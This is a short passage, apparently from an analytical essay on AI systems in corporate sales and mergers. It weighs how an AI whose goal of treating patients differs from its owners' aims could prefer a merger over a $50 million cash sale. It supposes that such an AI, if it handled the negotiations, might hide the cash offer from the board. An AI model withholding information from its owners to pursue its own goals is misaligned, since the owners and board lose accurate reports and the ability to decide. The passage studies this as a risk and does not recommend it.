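A purchase could preserve the target's goals by accident. A buyer that wanted an AI system's skills might keep running the system without knowing exactly what its goals were.

The choice between a sale and a merger is an ordinary business decision unless the AI's goals differ from its owners', in which case they may favor different outcomes. Suppose that B's company is failing and a profit-seeking buyer offers its owners $50 million in cash, while A offers no cash but a weight of 0.1 in a joint successor. The owners would probably take the money. Measured by the goal of treating patients, the sale might be worth nothing and the merger 5.6, so an AI with only that goal would recommend the merger. If that AI also handled the negotiations, it might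 not tell the board about the $50 million offer.
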